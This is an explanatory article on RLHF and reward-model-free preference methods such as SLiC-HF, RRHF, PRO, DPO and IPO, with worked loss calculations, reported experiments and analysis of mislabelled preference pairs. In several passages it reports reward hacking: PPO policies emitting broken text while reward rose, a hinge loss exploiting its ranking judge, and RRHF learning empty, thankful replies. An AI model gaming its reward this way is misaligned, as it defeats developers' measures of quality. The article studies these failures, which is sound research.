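# Contrastive and likelihood-based alternatives to RLHF, and how they handle noisy preference data

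## Preference pairs and the RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt, developers train a second model to predict those comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its responses highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the developers of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini used versions of it.

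Since 2023, researchers have proposed simpler methods that omit reinforcement learning. These methods train the language model on the comparisons with an ordinary loss, a measure of error that training reduces. The loss falls as the model gives the preferred response more probability relative to the rejected one, and developers often add a term that teaches the model to imitate good responses. These methods need less computation than RLHF. They also learn directly from human comparisons, which include mistakes, nearly arbitrary choices and pairs in which both answers are bad.

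### The probability of a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of RLHF to pretrained language models, uses this formula. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Here, each action is the choice of the next token. The notation π(y | x) means the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x.

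Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives numbers too small to handle, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. Suppose a response has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9. The product is 0.09. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −0.223, −1.386 and −0.105, and they sum to −2.408, the logarithm of 0.09. This sum is the sequence log-likelihood. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives −0.602, the length-normalised log-likelihood.

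The sum and the average can rank responses differently. A second response of eight tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a sequence log-likelihood of −2.853 and an average of −0.357 per token, so the short response ranks higher by the sum and the long one ranks higher by the average. Every extra token makes the sum more negative, so summing penalizes long responses regardless of their quality.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

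Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the log-likelihood of supplied responses, usually demonstrations by human writers. It gives every token of a demonstration the same positive weight, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows by writing SFT and the reinforcement learning methods in one common form. SFT cannot mark one response as worse than another, and the quality of the demonstrations limits the result. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about summarisation, where the reference summaries often come from web pages and may be mediocre.

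A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, a chosen response (y_w, for "win") that a labeller marked as better and a rejected response (y_l, for "lose") marked as worse. Ziegler and colleagues turned to comparisons after finding in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

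Labellers can produce many pairs at once by ranking several responses to the same prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed each InstructGPT labeller between four and nine responses to a prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from pairs to numerical scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each item has a hidden positive strength and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rewrites each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score r, which turns the formula into

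P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88.

A reward model is a network that supplies the scores. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and read that number at the end of the response. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights under which the labels they collected are most probable. For one pair this means minimising

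loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below. The loss is therefore large when the model's scores strongly contradict a label, and because the formula doesn't account for labelling errors, it is just as large when the label is wrong.

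The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Rafailov and colleagues state in two lemmas that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy in the reinforcement learning stage. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so developers set it by hand. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, did the same with human-written reference summaries.

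Two bad responses with true scores of −5 and −6 produce the same pattern of labels as two good ones with scores of 6 and 5, so a preference label doesn't indicate whether the chosen response is good.

### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT followed what became the standard pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled all the pairs from these rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time.

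The third stage needs only prompts, 31,000 of them in this case. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates a response to each prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β · ( log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) )

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The pipeline uses reinforcement learning because picking a token is a discrete step, so developers cannot backpropagate the score through the sampled text as they would in ordinary training.

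The bracket's average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. With β at a common value of 0.05, doubling a response's probability makes the bracket 0.69 and the penalty only 0.035 points. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to a string whose log-likelihood under the reference model is −60, the penalty is about 3 points. The penalty is therefore small for ordinary changes of emphasis and large for text that the SFT model would practically never produce. That matters because the reward model learned from ordinary text, and its scores on anything else are unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

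The results made the method popular. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Four models and a sampling loop

Standard PPO involves four models at once. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, describe the common arrangement:

| Model | Starting point | Changes during PPO? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
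| Policy (or actor) | SFT model | Yes | Generates the responses; the model that developers keep |
| Value model (or critic) | Reward model | Yes | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come |
| Reward model | Result of stage two | No | Scores the finished response |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | Supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty |

PPO uses a value model because the reward model's score arrives only at the final token, while the other tokens carry only their share of the KL penalty. PPO therefore needs an estimate of which tokens helped. It compares what happened after each token with what the value model had predicted, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether that token's probability should go up or down. PPO also limits each change. With the usual setting of 0.2, moving a token's probability further stops improving the objective once it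 has moved about 20% from its value at sampling time in the direction the advantage favours. Some later algorithms do without the value model. GRPO, which Wang and colleagues also cover, still has to sample a group of responses to each prompt, and it compares each response with the group instead.

Generating responses is the slow part of RLHF training. *ReaL* (2024) counts six model calls in each training iteration: one to generate responses, three to score them with the reward, value and reference models, and two to update the policy and the value model. Scoring a finished response takes one pass through a network, because its tokens can be processed in parallel, while generating one takes a new pass for every token. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured graphics processors running below 40% utilisation during generation, and found that a few long responses can delay a whole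 batch. Generation takes up a larger share of training time as responses get longer, according to *Jet-RL* (2026). In one set-up with a 7-billion-parameter model, Santacroce and colleagues recorded 17.2 seconds per sample for generation and scoring, compared with 1.5 seconds for the update.

The loop is also fragile because the policy produces its own training data. If it drifts towards text that the reward model overrates, the next batch contains more of that text. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes early PPO runs in which the policy soon produced empty lines, random characters and broken word endings while its reward rose. In two runs by Huang and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policy ran words together without spaces, and its KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. At their β of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25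 points, but the inflated reward scores more than offset this, so both runs were successful by the training objective. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

Small implementation choices affect whether a run works. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 such details, some of them easy to miss. For example, leaving on dropout, a routine technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, makes the log-probabilities irreproducible, which corrupts both the KL penalty and PPO's limit on policy changes. They list 14 settings for PPO and four for the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model.

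PPO is still workable. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for all three stages, without searching for a better one, and the judge preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the human summaries nearly 80% of the time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also reports stable training from a simple implementation with a fixed β, though runs with a larger reward model did better with a lower β. PPO is difficult because it takes expertise and a large computing budget, and many groups are short of both.

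### Putting the comparison into the loss

The alternatives replace the reward model's score with one based on the log-likelihood that the policy already assigns to every response. A developer runs the policy over the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l, computes a score s for each from its token log-probabilities, and applies a loss that shrinks as s(y_w) − s(y_l) grows. Both responses already exist, so the training step generates nothing, and it needs no value model or separate reward model. Some methods use a reward model to rank candidate responses, but only once, before the training loop.

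In RLHF, a developer can test the reward model on held-out comparisons before it influences the policy. Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons remove this test, and a mislabeled pair lowers the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

The size of the correction then depends on how a method computes s. Suppose a labeller chose the four-token response from the earlier example over the eight-token one. If s is the summed log-likelihood, the policy already scores the chosen response higher, by 0.445. If s is the average log-likelihood per token, the policy scores it lower, by 0.245, so the same label requires a larger correction.

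## Ranking losses on response likelihood: SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO

Researchers at Google and Alibaba released SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO between April and June 2023. All three methods score a response by the likelihood the policy gives it, without a reference model, and add an SFT term that raises the likelihood of one good response. SLiC-HF uses the sequence log-likelihood and compares two responses at a time, while RRHF and PRO divide the log-likelihood by response length and can train on a whole ranked list of responses.

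### Calibrating likelihoods

Fine-tuning for summarisation usually uses one reference summary per document. The model isn't trained to compare plausible summaries, so its likelihoods are a poor guide to quality. This affects beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial responses at each step and returns the most likely finished one. A wider search finds more likely responses, but beyond a certain width their quality falls.

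Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, proposed sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They generated several candidates from a fine-tuned model, scored each by its similarity to the reference rather than by human preference, and trained the model further to give more similar candidates a higher likelihood.

They also compared four versions of the loss on four summarisation datasets, using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference. A hinge loss that required the same gap between every pair of candidates improved the average score by 4.27%. The improvement was 3.63% when the required gap was larger for candidates that differed more in similarity, 3.49% with a loss over the whole list, and 3.47% with a loss that maximised the expected similarity. They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more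 than the exact similarity values. The differences are small, but SLiC-HF uses the best-scoring loss.

### The SLiC-HF loss

SLiC-HF replaces similarity to a reference with human preference. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues minimise

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ · log π(y_ref | x)

The SLiC-HF loss takes a prompt, a chosen response, a rejected response and a third response, y_ref. Its first part is a hinge loss with a target margin δ, which SLiC-HF sets to 1. Once the chosen response's log-likelihood exceeds the rejected one's by at least δ, this part is zero and the pair has no further effect. Until then, each training step raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, all with equal weight.

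The hinge loss gives a pair the same weight however far it is from the target, whereas the gradient of a reward model's logistic loss gradually shrinks as the scores come to agree with the label. If the label is flipped, the hinge loss keeps pushing the policy in the wrong direction until the policy prefers the worse response by the full margin.

The second part, the SFT term, has weight λ and raises the likelihood of y_ref, which can be the original reference or the best of the model's own samples. It serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF but doesn't require a second copy of the weights.

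Developers can get the pairs in two ways. The direct version trains directly on the human comparisons. The sample-and-rank version first trains a judge on those comparisons, then samples eight responses to each prompt from the SFT model and has the judge compare them in a knockout tournament. Each of the seven matches yields a training pair.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues tested two models for judging summaries. The ranking model, which compares two summaries and picks the better one, agreed with 73.23% of held-out human labels. The reward model, which scores one summary at a time, agreed with 71.34%. Both disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels, and sample-and-rank replaces errors in the human labels with errors made by whichever model ranks the summaries.

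### The TL;DR experiment

The main test of SLiC-HF used Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The dataset has about 117,000 training posts with reference summaries, plus 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected earlier on summaries from other models. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues trained a policy with 770 million parameters, and their ranking and reward models had 11 billion each. For automatic evaluation, they counted how often the ranking model ranked the policy's summary above the reference.

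| Training | Words per summary | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.57 | 44.96% |
| More SFT, on the human-chosen summaries | 31.22 | 51.65% |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples (ranking model) | 28.26 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.03 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank (reward model) | 38.44 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank (ranking model) | 37.96 | 86.21% |

Imitating the human-chosen summaries helped only a little. Adding the rejected summaries through the hinge loss raised the win rate by more than 30 points, so by this measure most of the gain came from contrasting chosen summaries with rejected ones.

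The direct version's hinge loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. The 82.92% comes from a checkpoint that the researchers selected with the ranking model, so even the direct version relied on that model to decide when to stop. They suspect this instability arose because the human comparisons cover summaries by other models, which their own model might rarely write. The sample-and-rank version, which trains on the model's own outputs, converged reliably.

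Another problem with the win rates is that the ranking model used to judge the results also built the training pairs for the best row of the table, so a policy that had merely learned that model's quirks would score well. When the reward model built the pairs instead, sample-and-rank scored 82.42%, no better than the direct version. The ranking model's higher accuracy may explain some of the gap between the two sample-and-rank scores, and using the same model to build the pairs and judge the results may explain the rest.

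Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), some of whom also worked on SLiC-HF, ran a similar comparison with additional judges in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They dropped the SFT term and used a setting equivalent to a target margin of 20. Their ranking model gave the direct version a win rate of 86.92% and sample-and-rank 90.15%. PaLM 2-L, a large language model prompted to compare summaries, gave 60.54% and 67.34%. The ranking model's figures were more than 20 points higher, but sample-and-rank had the higher win rate under both judges, and its lead was wider under PaLM 2-L. A third judge, a separate reward model trained on the same human data, put the two versions less than half a point apart.

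Liu, Zhao and colleagues say the hinge loss showed reward hacking on this task, because it received higher scores than other losses from the ranking model but lower scores from PaLM 2-L. On a dialogue dataset, PaLM 2-L rated the direct version's answers above the human-chosen ones 15.69% of the time, compared with 30.66% for sample-and-rank. In one example, a user asks for the fastest way to send a letter, and the SLiC model answers with a repetitive list that describes an envelope as "very fast".

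To check the original results, human raters compared four summaries for each of 100 posts. They chose the sample-and-rank summary as the best 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and those from the SFT model and the model with more SFT 5% each.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues then compared their policy with PPO, using the published summaries of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model rather than training their own. Raters preferred SLiC-HF with the ranking model to PPO 66% of the time, which was statistically significant. They preferred SLiC-HF with the reward model 56% of the time, which was not significant. Raters also preferred the smaller SFT model that SLiC-HF started from to OpenAI's SFT model 56% of the time, again without significance. The reward-model version therefore shows no clear gain over PPO beyond what its starting point might account for.

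Length also complicates the 66% figure, because those SLiC-HF summaries averaged 36.9 words and the PPO summaries 33.0. When the researchers controlled for length, the two methods performed about equally well. The experiment supports the claim that SLiC-HF can match an existing PPO model on summarisation with a much smaller policy, though it needed an 11-billion-parameter judge. Enlarging the policy to 11 billion parameters raised the ranker win rate to 96.10%, while sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of eight barely changed the win rate.

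### RRHF and the average log-likelihood

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, start from several responses to each prompt. These can come from the model being trained, from other models or from people. A reward model or human labellers score them, and the policy assigns each response i its length-normalised log-likelihood, p_i. The loss is

loss = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j) − log π(y_best | x)

where the sum covers every pair in which response j has the higher reward. If the policy already gives the better response the higher average, the pair contributes nothing. If not, training raises the better response's average and lowers the other's. A response that is out of order with several others receives a push from each of those pairs. There is no target margin, because Yuan and colleagues got good results without one and found it time-consuming to tune.

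The SFT term applies to the response with the highest reward. In the published formula, it sums over tokens, while the ranking term averages over them. Each token of a 40-token best response therefore gets 40 times as much weight from the SFT term as from one misordered pair. Multiplying the ranking term by 10 or 100 made results worse in early trials. But the ranking term still helped, since training raised the average reward from −1.18 to −1.03 with both terms and only to −1.14 without the ranking term.

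### What length normalisation changes

Suppose a labeller prefers a 40-token response to a 20-token one. The policy gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected response −1.2. The chosen response is more likely per token, but the sums are −40 and −24, so the sequence log-likelihood ranks the rejected response higher.

With a target margin of 1, the SLiC-HF loss is max(0, 1 + 40 − 24) = 17. To bring this to zero through the chosen response alone, the policy would have to raise that response's average log-probability per token from −1.0 to −0.575. The RRHF ranking loss is max(0, −1.2 + 1.0) = 0, so only the SFT term affects training on this pair.

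If the labeller had preferred the short response instead, SLiC-HF's hinge loss would be zero, because the short response already leads by 16, while RRHF's would be 0.2. The two methods therefore learn from opposite labels on the same pair. With summed likelihoods, the loss tends to be large when the chosen response is long and zero when it is short, whether or not the label is right. A flipped label may therefore have no effect if it favours a short response, but can cause a large change if it favours a long one.

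This imbalance may contribute to the growth in output length in SLiC-HF's direct version. It can't be the whole explanation, because the sample-and-rank version uses the same sums and its outputs settled at about 38 words.

But averaging lets predictable filler raise the score. If the 20-token response had ten more tokens, each with probability 0.95, its sum would fall slightly to −24.5, but its average would rise from −1.2 to −0.82, above the chosen response's −1.0. Averaging also makes each token's weight in the gradient depend on response length. In a misordered pair, each token of a 40-token response gets half the weight of a token in a 20-token response.

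Summed likelihoods can work well when the candidates resemble what the model would write. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues tested the original SLiC and found that turning off length normalisation during beam search lowered an ordinary fine-tuned model's average ROUGE score by about 5%. The SLiC-calibrated model's score barely fell, so training on sums had largely corrected the length bias. A later method, *SimPO* (2024), combines the average log-likelihood with a target margin.

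### PRO: a loss over the whole list

RRHF splits a ranking into separate pairs. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, treat it as a series of choices instead. The policy should first pick the best of n responses, then the best of the remaining n − 1, and so on down the list. With p_k again standing for the average log-likelihood of the response ranked k, the basic ranking loss is

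loss = − Σ log [ exp(p_k) / (exp(p_k) + exp(p_k+1) + … + exp(p_n)) ], summed over k = 1 to n − 1

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to one. At each step, training raises the average of the response that should win and lowers those of the responses ranked below it, pushing the most likely of them down the most. The formula closely resembles the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings. PRO adds an SFT term on the top response, weighted by 0.05 · (n − 1)², so the term counts for more as the list gets longer.

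With only two responses, PRO's loss becomes the logistic loss from reward modelling, applied to average log-likelihoods. For the 40-token and 20-token pair, it is −log σ(0.2), or 0.60. RRHF's hinge loss is already zero for this pair, but PRO's softmax loss never quite reaches zero, so training continues to widen the gap, here with 45% of the maximum gradient.

The basic version of PRO treats a response that is almost as good as the winner the same as one that is far worse. Song and colleagues therefore divide each response's score by a temperature. For a losing response, the temperature is one over the reward gap between it and the winner. The winner's score gets the smallest of these temperatures. A reward model supplies the gaps, so PRO needs one even when people have ranked the responses.

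For two responses, this amounts to multiplying the difference in averages by the reward gap. In the running example, a reward gap of 2 gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.80, while a gap of 0.1 gives 0.05, so a near-tie has about one-sixteenth of the influence of a clear preference. If the reward model scores the rejected response higher, the gap is negative and the formula trains the policy against the label. The temperature can therefore correct a flipped pair when the reward model is right, but it reverses a correctly labeled pair when the reward model is wrong.

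Near-ties get less protection in longer lists. Suppose the winner has an average of −1.0 and two other responses each have −1.2, with rewards 0.1 and 2 points below the winner's. In the first choice, the formula pushes the much worse response down only about twice as hard as the near-tie.

In Song and colleagues' tests, the temperature made little difference while the SFT term was present. Removing the temperature changed the average reward from 55.35 to 55.04 on the original human pairs, and from 67.97 to 68.40 when each prompt also had a response from ChatGPT. Without the SFT term, removing the temperature lowered the reward on the human pairs much more, from 53.25 to 46.17. They suggest that both the temperature and the SFT term keep training from penalizing good responses too harshly.

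The evidence for ranking whole lists is also modest. When Song and colleagues kept only the first choice from each three-response list, the reward fell by 0.61 points in one dataset and 0.22 in another. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared several losses on identical lists of eight responses, with PaLM 2-L as the judge. On the TL;DR task, win rates against the reference were 67.16% for the pairwise hinge loss, 67.09% for the pairwise logistic loss and 67.13% for the PRO-style list loss. On dialogue, they were 42.07%, 44.80% and 43.25%. The study left out PRO's temperature and measured likelihoods against a reference model instead of dividing by length, so it tested the list loss, not PRO as a whole.

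Liu, Qin and colleagues got better results with a loss that did use the reward values. It weighted each pair by the size of the reward gap and by the responses' positions in the policy's own ranking, and reached 68.26% on TL;DR and 47.90% on dialogue. In the original SLiC experiments, however, a fixed target margin beat one that varied with similarity. Whether reward gaps help may depend on how the loss uses them. CLHA, a later method that builds on RRHF and PRO, also includes reward scores in its loss.

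### Results on the Helpful and Harmless data

Both Alibaba groups tested their methods on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains about 161,000 training pairs of assistant responses. In each pair, a person marked one response as preferred.

Yuan and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and gave RRHF six responses per prompt, four sampled from the starting model and the two from the dataset. They used the same public reward model to rank the responses, provide the reward for PPO and score the results, so the automatic comparison is circular in the same way as the SLiC-HF experiment. Starting from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA model, RRHF and PPO both reached an average reward of −1.03. A different sampling method raised RRHF's average to −0.96. Starting from LLaMA itself, RRHF scored −1.34 and PPO −1.62.

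Human judges rated RRHF and PPO about equal. In 100 comparisons between the Alpaca-based models, RRHF won 27, PPO won 25 and 48 were ties. RRHF also beat the dataset's chosen responses 59 to 11, with 30 ties. The judges gave identical answers on only 57.7% of the examples they had in common, so the two-win difference between RRHF and PPO is not meaningful.

RRHF depended heavily on the quality of its training responses. When Yuan and colleagues used only the dataset's two responses per prompt, all three starting models ended with an average reward of −1.31, worse than Alpaca's −1.18 before RRHF training. Across their runs with responses sampled in advance, the trained model's average reward was close to the average reward of the best response in each training group. RRHF therefore approximates best-of-n sampling, in which a developer generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest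 reward. If the best response to a prompt is poor, ranking the others correctly below it won't compensate.

Training also made the policy's likelihoods a better guide to human preference. Before training, Alpaca's average log-likelihood was higher for the human-chosen response in 45.13% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. After RRHF, the figure was 61.75%, compared with 68.49% for the reward model that had ranked the responses.

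When RRHF generated new samples during training, the reward jumped to 0.34, but the model had learned to produce friendly, empty replies full of thanks and offers of help. A KL penalty fixed this and gave a reward of −0.86, though it required the reference model and extra tuning that RRHF was meant to avoid.

Song and colleagues reported a larger advantage over RLHF. They trained LLaMA-7B and scored the results with a reward model that they had kept out of training:

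| Method | Human pairs only | With an added ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the top response | 48.83 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 63.12 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 67.97 |

Adding one ChatGPT response per prompt improved every method by more than the methods differed from each other. With it, plain SFT on the top-ranked answer beat both RLHF and RRHF, so imitating a stronger model accounted for much of the improvement. The RLHF baseline also looks weak, since it beat SFT by only 0.1 points on the human pairs. In a human evaluation, PRO trained on those pairs won 22.5% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses, lost 21.25% and tied the rest.

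*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) later compared these methods on the same dataset, using Llama 2 7B and a carefully tuned version of PPO, and found a very different ranking. An independent reward model scored RRHF at 0.523 and PRO at 0.529, both slightly below the SFT model's 0.532, and PPO at 0.718. When GPT-4 compared each method with the SFT model, RRHF won 29% of comparisons and lost 34%, PRO won 34% and lost 33%, and PPO won 58% and lost 13%. The study concentrated on PPO and DPO, so RRHF and PRO may have received less tuning. Even so, the gap suggests that weak PPO baselines and the extra responses from other models explain much of the early results.

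## Direct preference optimisation and its relatives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores a response by how its likelihood has changed from the reference model, rather than by the likelihood alone. Rafailov and colleagues derived this score from the RLHF objective and argued that minimising the DPO loss leads to the same optimal policy as RLHF. SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO came with no such argument. Developers have used DPO on models in the Llama and Mistral families. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compared more than ten variants of it.

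### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

over its own responses. Dividing by −β turns this into a search for the lowest average of log(π / π_ref) − r / β. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r / β). These products don't add up to one, so Rafailov and colleagues divide them by their sum over all possible responses, the partition function Z(x):

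π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The objective is now to minimise the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π*.

Suppose only three responses exist, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the optimal policy assigns them probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β at 0.1, the third response has a probability above 0.9999.

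A real language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Replacing the unknown π* with the policy in training, and fitting it to the labels by maximum likelihood, gives the DPO loss:

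m = β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

loss = −log σ(m)

Here m is the implicit reward margin. The loss is the same one that trains a reward model, with a scaled log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. The same cancellation works for rankings of several responses and produces a list loss like PRO's, but with log-ratios instead of average log-likelihoods.

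When the SFT model that produced the responses wasn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference model. The reference model's log-likelihoods never change, so a developer can compute them once before training starts.

### One pair in numbers

Take the 40-token chosen response and the 20-token rejected response from the earlier comparison of SLiC-HF and RRHF, and let β be 0.1.

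| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under the policy | −40 | −24 |
| Log-likelihood under the reference model | −42 | −23 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward (β times the log-ratio) | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The implicit reward margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69.

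SLiC-HF's hinge loss for this pair was 17, mostly because the longer response has a lower total log-probability. The reference model also gives that response a low total, so DPO removes most of the difference by subtracting it. Some effect of length remains because small changes per token add up. A gain of 0.05 per token gives a log-ratio of 2 for a 40-token response but only 1 for a 20-token response. DPO-trained models can write answers much longer than either response in the training pairs, and Zhao and colleagues got consistently shorter answers when they divided each log-ratio by the response's length.

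The policy can still favour the rejected response when the margin is positive. In the example, training has narrowed the gap between the log-likelihoods only from 19 to 16, so the policy still gives the rejected response about nine million times as much probability as the chosen one. The margin also doesn't show how each response's likelihood changed. If the chosen response's log-likelihood had fallen by 10 and the rejected one's by 13, the margin would still be 0.3.

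### Why a flipped pair can pull hard

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, which is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training and 0.43 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

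The weight approaches zero as the margin grows and one as the margin becomes strongly negative. For example, a margin of 3 gives a weight of 0.05, and a margin of −3 gives 0.95. This concentrates training on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, which helps when the labels are right.

If the policy has learned from other examples to prefer clear answers, a pair whose label wrongly favours the muddled answer will have a negative margin. The better the policy has learned the general pattern, the more negative this margin and the larger the pair's weight. One flipped pair at −3 has as much weight as 20 correctly labelled pairs at 3. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, that mislabelled pairs often end up where DPO's weight is largest, so the policy can overfit them. A hard but correctly labelled pair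 can have the same margin as a mislabelled one, so lowering the weight of one lowers the weight of the other.

Each pair's weight in the DPO gradient starts at one half and can't exceed one, so a flipped pair's weight can at most double during training. Its relative influence grows mainly because the weights of the correctly labelled pairs shrink.

### IPO: a finite target

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If all the labels for a pair point the same way, as they must when a dataset contains only one label per pair, no finite margin minimises it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, uses a squared loss with a fixed target instead:

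loss = [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) − 1 / (2τ) ]²

The coefficient τ corresponds to DPO's β. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5. The example pair has a log-ratio difference of 3, so its loss is 4, and training widens the difference until it reaches 5. If the difference exceeds 5, the gradient reverses.

Azar and colleagues derived this loss from a more general objective, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also sets out. The policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer its response to one from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p. According to *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), choosing the inverse sigmoid, Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), gives the objective that RLHF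 and DPO share.

The choice matters most for near-certain preferences. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the inverse sigmoid, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4. Under IPO, the same changes add 0.009 and 0.1. Azar and colleagues argued that near-certain preferences therefore lead DPO to overfit the data and effectively ignore the KL penalty. IPO also does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

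The difference is easy to calculate for a single pair that many people have labelled. With β and τ both at 0.1, the two losses are lowest at these log-ratio differences:

| Share of labels favouring the first response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
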